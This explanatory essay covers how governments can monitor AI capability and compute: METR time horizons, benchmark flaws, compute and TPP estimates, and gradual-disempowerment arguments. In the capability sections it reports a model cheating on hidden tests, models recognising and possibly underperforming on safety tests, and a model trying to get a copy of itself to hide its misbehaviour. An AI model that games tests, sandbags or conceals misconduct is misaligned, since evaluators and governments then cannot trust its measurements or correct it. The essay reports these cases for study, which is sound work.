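# Long-term government monitoring of AI capability and computing power under uncertain measurement

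## What governments are trying to track, and why it takes years

Long-term government monitoring of AI means keeping a continuous public record of what AI systems can do, how much computing power goes into them, and how they change the economy and politics. Its purpose is to identify trends, which takes years of comparable measurements, whereas a product test or accident inquiry covers one system at one moment. The methods for measuring AI are new and go out of date quickly, so a government that wants to prepare for AI has to plan with figures it knows are incomplete.

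### The basic terms

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* defines AI as a machine's ability to reach a goal by performing cognitive tasks. *AI capability* means what such a system can do when someone uses it well, since a model that fails a task in a hasty test may pass it with a more patient tester. A typical measurement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In late 2023, models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time, and by the time of the report they completed them more than 40% of the time.

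*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it in chips or in operations. The unit for training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific assessment. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete a run of that size, and 40,000 such chips would need about a month if none were ever idle.

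A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The models that qualify keep changing, which makes it harder to compare this year's frontier with last year's.

Governments also distinguish between *acute* and *chronic* risks. An acute risk is a single event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity. A chronic risk causes gradual harm over years. For example, fabricated video and audio may slowly make people unwilling to believe any recording, even a genuine one from their own health ministry. The UK's National Risk Register covers the most serious acute risks, while the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including the use and capability of AI.

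Chronic and acute risks affect each other. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* page, chronic trends can change how likely an acute risk is and how much damage it does, as a warming climate does with floods. Similarly, a blackout would do more damage in a country where nobody trusts official announcements any more.

### How a risk builds up without an alarm

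That interaction is central to a distinction the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A "decisive" risk is a single abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk comes from many ordinary AI systems, each causing limited, local damage. The damage spreads through connected institutions and makes society less resilient, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

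Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 that has lived for years with AI-made propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and heavy unemployment. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who already distrusted each other riot, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate. A more resilient society might have withstood the same attack. This is a thought experiment with invented figures, such as the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. It shows that the pathway is coherent, but not how likely it is.

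Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without the trigger altogether. Their argument runs like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve people tolerably well, and nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
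3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If all of them drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

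The argument depends mostly on the unintended kind of influence, which is easy to miss because every society has always had it. The nearest thing to a precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue or something like it. Such a government depends less on taxes from its citizens, so it can listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues, who draw this comparison, expect governments to become similarly less dependent on citizens if AI profits replace wages as the tax base. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, so this would be a very large change.

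This process would be hard to monitor because the usual indicators would look good midway through it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which GDP grows fast, crime falls and public services improve, while people's share in decisions shrinks. They also concede that for many of these systems nobody has an outside standard for measuring the drift. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single defining event, and places much of its management downstream, in how society absorbs AI. But the paper takes its pathway from an existing disempowerment scenario, so it isn't independent evidence that the pathway is real.

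### Is there not plenty of time to correct course?

The obvious objection is that slow processes give people time to see what is happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a version of this objection to both papers. He points out that the feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse. The damage never provokes a reaction that slows it down, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He finds this implausible because people fought over and redirected earlier technologies as well as adopting them.

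Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that people may notice the process and still fail to stop it, because their means of resistance erode along with everything else. They expect firms that profit from replacing workers to spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion. They also doubt that one institution will rescue another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, would repair household budgets but move the burden from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

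Neither side has proved its case. The reply explains how resistance could fail but does not show that it will. Jedlička draws his analogies, which he himself calls heuristic, from technologies that left human labour indispensable, and whether AI will do so is in dispute. But his objection also helps the case for monitoring. He argues that people respond more to their interpretation of a situation than to the situation itself, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. If so, a correction can come too late or address the wrong problem, and extra time is useful only to a society with decent information about where it stands.

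It is harder to say whether anyone can supply that information. To the objection that nobody could track so many small, interacting disruptions, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it points to what a targeted monitoring system should watch. This reply seems hasty, since she admits elsewhere in the paper that researchers have yet to identify the warning signals that would show a society nearing a threshold.

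### Risk and deep uncertainty

A government can calculate the expected cost of some dangers. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This is *risk* in the strict sense, where somebody can state the probabilities. Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

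The dispute over gradual disempowerment involves deep uncertainty, because there are no past cases to estimate a frequency from and the two camps disagree about whether feedback makes a drift grow or shrink. A toy calculation, which comes from neither camp, shows why this disagreement matters. Let x be the size of the drift this year and (1 + k)x its size next year. If k is +0.2, a drift of 1 grows to 1.2 after one year and 6.2 after ten. If k is −0.2, it shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.1. A rough instrument could hardly distinguish the two cases after one year. The difference is obvious after ten years, but by then the growing drift is already six times its original size. A government therefore has reason to start measuring early and to make plans before the experts agree.

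### A proposal from 2021

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI developer, described what a standing programme of such measurements might look like. They observed that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which they considered too slow.

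Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is doing so continually so that changes show up. In 2018, for example, the Gender Shades project found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST studied more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Both studies measured systems at a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continually, because developers keep updating their products and a system that passes a test may fail it a few months later.

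Governments would monitor systems already in use for bias, unreliability and other harms. To anticipate later developments, they would also track which research fields were attracting papers, how scores on standard tests were changing, how much data, money and compute projects used, and how mature AI had become in areas such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. According to the paper, technologies that were affecting society in 2021 had spent well over a decade in research, so an attentive government could have anticipated them.

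The state would set the questions, keep the core datasets and search tools, and contract out some of the technical work to universities and companies. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the core inside government so that policymakers would see the results and civil servants would learn the subject. They advised starting with small pilot projects, each for a government team with a specific need.

They hoped monitoring would serve several purposes. Regulators could check whether products still complied with the law, and published rankings would give firms a reason to improve. Impact assessments could use the same measures. Ministries could compare their country's AI research with other countries' and direct funding accordingly. Early warning is the purpose most relevant to long-term planning. For systems such as language models, using more compute in development tends to increase the potential for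 benefit and harm, so a government that knows where large amounts of compute are concentrated has some idea who will soon have a powerful model. By comparing several data series, it can also learn, for instance, whether AI for attacking computer networks is advancing faster than AI for defending them.

Whittlestone and Clark assumed that the AI sector would keep producing usable public data, an assumption that has held up poorly. They also expected governments to ask for no more access than an ordinary customer gets, apart from some confidential sharing on security matters.

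### What Britain lacked in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company built the dataset. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) cites this as a reason for governments to stop depending on what companies choose to publish. The Institute, a British research body for data and AI, concluded that the UK government had neither the infrastructure nor the tools to track AI effectively.

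Others were keeping imperfect records. Venture capitalists and a Stanford team each published an annual survey, which in this field can be out of date within months. The research group Epoch kept a database of compute and other figures for more than 500 models, but it had to estimate whatever developers didn't disclose and would miss models they never released. The AI Incident Database drew on news stories and users' submissions, so it tended to cover spectacular failures more than minor faults that affect everyone. Any of these projects could run out of money or volunteers.

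A government can require disclosure in a standard format and receive commercial secrets in confidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed piloting three measures immediately: a national register of harms and failures from AI, regular figures on compute use and expected demand, and advance notice from companies planning large training runs. It also wanted a central body to deal with the makers of foundation models (general-purpose systems on which other firms build their products), since otherwise every sector's regulator would have to examine the same few models separately.

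In a white paper of March 2023, the government announced central functions for horizon scanning and for assessing risks across sectors, but the first versions were not due for more than a year. Delays this long are common even for modest schemes. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, rich countries typically need at least six months to develop a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and one developing economy took eighteen months. AISI's test results have since filled the part of the gap that concerns AI capability.

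### The monitoring cycle

A working programme repeats five steps. Officials *observe* by running tests, counting chips and collecting statistics. Analysts *estimate* what the results mean for the present and the next few years. Someone with authority *decides* what to do, and agencies *act*. Then all of them compare what happened with what they had expected and *revise* the tests, the estimates or the rules.

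A government might test each new frontier model for hacking skill and agree to strengthen electricity companies' defences once models reach a certain level. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. If a model recognised the government's test and performed below its best, its score would be too low. Analysts would forecast that the danger was years away, the minister would see no reason to spend money, and the electricity companies would change nothing. Updating the forecast after the next test should correct the mistake, but if that test had the same flaw, its score would match the old forecast.

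Even if the test is fixed, the programme can still fail at a later stage. Analysts may judge models by their compute, which the Ada Lovelace Institute warned could become a poorer guide as developers learn to do more with less. A sound estimate may not reach anyone who can use it. Whittlestone and Clark thought the natural way for their own proposal to fail was for the measurement body to lack the right links to policy. The minister may decide promptly but find that the upgrades take longer than the forecast allowed. If nobody revises the level that officials chose for this year's models, it will stay in force long after hackers have better models.

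## Measuring what AI systems can do

Most figures on AI capability come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Benchmark scores are percentages, which are awkward for long-term planning. A score of 70% on an easy test may reflect less skill than 30% on a hard one, and no model can score above 100%, however much it improves. The *time horizon* avoids some of these problems by measuring capability as the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the number of hours a skilled person needs to do it.

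METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By METR's estimate, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters now rely heavily on METR's chart of that trend, so it is useful to know how METR makes it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow tester cannot distort much. When METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.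 A model then attempts each task several times through a *scaffold*, a program that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Next METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. Let t be the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon and p its chance of success. The formula that METR (2026) sets out in a post of March 2026 comes to this:

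p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. The exponent β is the slope, and a larger β means that success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a hypothetical model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 at one hour and 1/4 at sixteen hours. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as task length rises by a factor of 16, so β is 1. Odds of 4 at one hour then give h = 4, so the 50% horizon is four hours. The 80% horizon is one hour.

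If the test has only five sixteen-hour tasks, a 20% success rate means the model solved one of them. If it solves one more, its odds at sixteen hours rise to 2/3, β drops to about 0.65, and the 50% horizon more than doubles, to 8.5 hours. The 80% horizon does not change.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who already knew the code would need less time.

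### The 2026 results

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included an extra term in the fit, which pulled β towards zero and flattened the curves. Removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so figures for individual models from before that date do not belong in the same series as later ones.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR calculates such an interval by randomly redrawing its tasks many times and recalculating the horizon each time. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, METR gave only "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks cannot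 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated on the same scaffold. In some tasks it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (5 to 40). If those attempts count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR discards them, several of the most informative long tasks have no data left, and the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

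METR considers none of the three robust. The choice is also a substantive one, because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown a skill, though not the one the task was meant to test, and a government worried about hacking might care more about the break-in than the answer. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

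METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is third-hand and comes without an uncertainty interval. Because the set of tasks has changed, comparing that figure with the twelve hours for Opus 4.6 would not give a valid growth rate.

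### Few long tasks, and models that solve most of them

According to METR, uncertainty about which tasks happen to be in the set is the largest source of error and often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228. Thirty-one of these tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of those 31. None is longer than 30 hours. The invented model above, with its five long tasks, is therefore only a slight exaggeration.

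The task timings are also rough. METR's March post estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise makes the best models look better than they are, because the tasks that look longest are likely to be those whose length somebody overestimated. Correcting for this might shorten recent 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

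The same post recalculates the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under several defensible choices, all of them after the March correction:

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

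In the second row, the horizon counterintuitively shrinks when the model does better, because of how the formula handles failures on trivial tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails such tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from a few published machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

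In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the human testers whose times set the task lengths an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers, and concludes that readers can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart. His criticism of the sample has some merit, and METR (2026) concedes in a January note that top engineers would be faster than its testers. But if the testers are uniformly slow, every task looks too long by the same factor, and the doubling time does not change. An error that affects only long tasks is a greater threat to the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility, since most of the long tasks have no human times and a consistent error in their estimated lengths would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

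These problems get worse as models get stronger. A benchmark *saturates* when models solve nearly everything in it, and METR (2026) already described its enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" in a February progress report. Testers can tell where a model's ability ends only if it fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 appeared twice as capable as GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was two months older. Lee observes that without a firm upper limit for Opus, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the benchmark had reached the limit of what it could measure. Harder tasks would help, but METR describes building and timing them as very expensive. A 100-hour task requires at least 100 hours of skilled work from each person timed on it.

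### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are broken. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and rewrote the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the original 170. Usually the description was confusing, the scoring contained a mistake or the task was easy to cheat on. Other test-makers have had the same trouble. Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI has audited SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. Broken tasks can lower scores by rejecting correct answers or raise them by accepting wrong ones.

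Repairing a test suite can also change earlier estimates. The new suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. All of these figures predate the March correction.

Faulty test tasks matter most when people need very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no errors among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero. A ministry therefore cannot use any published time horizon to determine when AI could safely run something on its own.

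### Getting the best out of a model, and being noticed

METR begins elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, with a small set of practice tasks. Staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, then run the full test. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, but customers will spend months finding better ways to use the model.

The testing set-up can change a model's results a little or a lot. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, which AISI developed, GPT-4o and o3 did measurably worse on the same tasks, though the changes in their horizons stayed well within the intervals. The effect was much larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into an unfamiliar game whose rules it must work out. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports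 that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which deletes the model's reasoning after each move, and 99.9% in one that lets the model keep it.

The standard set-up treats every company's model alike, so its figure is the right one for ranking models. The 99.9% figure is more relevant for judging what a determined user could achieve. Weak elicitation always underestimates what a model can do, and a tester who had tried only the standard set-up would have missed more than a third of this model's ability.

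Test recognition can also lower scores. METR saw hints of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This evidence does not show that Sol underperformed on purpose, and METR gave no estimate of any effect on its score. This error is harder to deal with than the others because a tester can compare two scaffolds by running both, but has no simple way to rerun a test without the model knowing it is being tested. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught it, and said that a future model with much less of it could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

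### From the test to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, and most involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to apply the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially in other areas too, but their lengths differed greatly. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

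OpenAI has begun to publish figures on how well its agents do real work. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

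The sharpest criticism of benchmark forecasts uses these data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that AI has an 80% success rate only on real tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, perhaps tenfold, because specialists work faster than the generalists it times.

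Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as a statement about jobs, but his choice of the 80% success rate makes the gap between benchmark and company results look larger than it does at 50%. In October, OpenAI's agents were already finishing nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is a working week, which, if correct, is ten to twenty times longer. The company data could also understate progress, because researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve. Even so, OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so Naam's evidence and METR's both show AI improving at this kind of work.

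The gap is probably widest on tasks that a computer cannot grade. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Combining many tests into one index

A composite index is designed not to depend on any single benchmark. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is again a logistic curve, with odds of success equal to e^(a(C − D)). A computer then estimates the values that best fit all the known scores together. An old model and a new one can be compared without having taken the same tests, provided that other models' scores connect those tests, so the index can continue after individual benchmarks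 have saturated.

The same procedure explains why old values change. If the slope is 1 and two models score 50% and 88% on a test, their log-odds are 0 and 2, so the models are 2 points apart. On a harder test added later, they score 12% and 73%, which is a gap of 3 points. A simple average of the two tests puts the gap at 2.5. If the newer model's value is the fixed point of the scale, the older model's value falls by half a point, although the model itself has not changed. A government that records index values over several years therefore has to store the edition of the index with each value, and recalculate the entire series whenever it compares years.

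A model that is excellent at mathematics but very poor at judgement can also have the same overall index as one that is moderately good at both. Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, including the ECI. The acceleration seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024, but Epoch AI warned that it might not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. In November METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, using the company's own version of such an index. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the data from public models alone could still be read as a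 single jump at Mythos with no other change in speed. Data from unreleased models ruled out that reading. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, while economists whom Naam cites think that higher spending explains much of it. Outsiders would struggle to settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

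### What state testers add

Britain's AISI keeps its own series of measurements of AI skills that matter directly to national security. In November 2025 it estimated how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling, and it made a new estimate in February 2026. The next models exceeded both estimates. The series is valuable partly because a different team produces it using different tasks, so METR's choice of tasks cannot explain the rise it shows.

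Two forecasts fell short within months, but that is weak evidence about future progress. The shortfall could reflect either a lasting acceleration or a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. AISI will need several more generations of models to tell which. Meanwhile, an electricity company that planned its defences around either forecast would be behind schedule.

### Which statements hold up

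Lower bounds on capability are the safest conclusions to draw from a test. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance make scores too low, so a model that scores well despite them can still do at least that much. Cheating, leaked answers and overestimated task lengths can make scores too high, and a careful tester has to remove their effects before stating the bound. The bound for Opus 4.6 is fairly robust, with a time horizon of more than five hours even after METR's harshest combination of adjustments. Upper bounds are harder to establish because a model may fail a test due to the scaffold, the task or its unwillingness to try, rather than a lack of ability.

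Rankings of models are reliable when the gaps are large and the test set-up is the same. Measurement errors for two models tend to be in the same direction, because a task that is unusually hard for one is often unusually hard for the other. METR says that comparisons between models are therefore a little more precise than the individual values. It also says it makes little sense to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

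The direction of change is even more certain. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even an error of two or three times barely changes the slope of a trend measured over several years. The rise is beyond reasonable doubt for software and other checkable work, but its speed over the past six months is uncertain, and forecasts of distant dates depend mostly on assumptions. In an AI Futures Project forecast cited in METR's January note, changing one poorly known parameter can shift the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

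Officials have to summarize all this for ministers before anyone decides how to respond. In June 2026 they could have written that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer five hours, and perhaps on much longer ones. They had no grounds for writing that it could not complete a hundred-hour task.

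## Measuring computing power

A government can test a model only after someone has built it, but it can measure computing power earlier, because a developer must buy or rent chips before training starts. Officials can try to estimate how many operations went into training a particular model, or how many chips exist, where they are and who uses them. The number of operations is easy to work out if the developer publishes a few figures, and close to guesswork otherwise.

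### Two estimates of one training run

A language model learns from text that software has cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers it adjusts as it learns are its *parameters*. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations:

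training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other.

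Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs to both formulas. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. For the second method, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces Meta's figure of 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Meta reports 41% utilisation for the main configuration with 16,384 chips:

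(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 19% higher. About half of the gap is because the rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives, which raises the first estimate to 4.1 × 10^25. The rest probably comes from time when the chips did no useful training. Meta's list of interruptions includes 148 from faulty processors, and a chip that sits idle during a repair still adds to the hours. The hours may also include later training stages that the token count omits.

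An error of 19% hardly matters when frontier models differ by factors of ten. Using the wrong inputs causes bigger errors. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, only some of the parameters are used for any one token, so *UberWeb* (2026), which uses the rule of six to compare open models, counts only the active ones. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens would have a training compute of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times too high.

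Counts of operations can also differ by a factor of two, depending on how an operation is defined. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Chip makers normally count it as two. If a reporting form doesn't specify the convention, the figures it collects can't be meaningfully added together.

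### When the developer publishes nothing

Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how much it had to assume, and gives each grade a 90% confidence interval. When the developer reports everything, or everything except utilisation, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor rises to 10 when there is more ambiguity, and to 31 when the estimate rests on little more than a credible range for the hardware and training time. GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had to work from second-hand reports about its chips and training time.

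With an uncertainty factor of 31, an estimate of 10^26 FLOP would be compatible with anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so it could not show whether the model had crossed a legal threshold at 10^26. Even the better grades depend on limited evidence in places. For example, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models when it analysed why training compute was growing.

Analysts can also estimate a model's compute from its test results. They plot the benchmark scores of models whose compute they know, fit a curve, and read off the compute that would explain the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. This can narrow the range, but it is circular if a government wants to use compute as a check on its capability tests, because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would also appear to have used less compute. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers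 can exclude them when they study how compute affects benchmark scores.

In June 2025 Epoch AI's database covered more than 900 notable models and had around 400 compute estimates, according to its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The gaps are worst for the models a government would most want figures on, the closed flagship models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. No public estimate for these models deserves much confidence, because outsiders don't have the parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours. The data therefore describe the frontier of 2024 much better than that of 2026.

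### Converting TPP into chips

FLOP measures the total work in a training run. Export officials need to know how fast a chip can work, and the US measure for this is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a rating of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it does 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same rating, 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look faster by quoting its speed on shorter, less precise numbers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), US controls cover any chip rated at 4,800 or more, so the H100's rating is more than three times the threshold.

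The TPP of a whole data centre is the sum of its chips' ratings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that sets an aggregate limit of 12 million TPP for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies. At 15,824 TPP each, that is 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a figure of about 750, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are consistent, since 330 chips would reach the limit at about 36,000 TPP each, which fits Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Estimates of computing power based on a chip count can easily be wrong by a factor of two if the chip isn't named.

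The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would need four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer uses, but ample for running models or training small ones.

TPP also does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, but the two have the same TPP. Memory makes a large difference to anyone running a big model for many users, so two data centres with equal TPP may not be equally useful.

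### Counting chips from sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate that number by dividing Nvidia's AI computing revenue among chip generations, based on the company's remarks to investors, and then dividing each generation's revenue by an average price.

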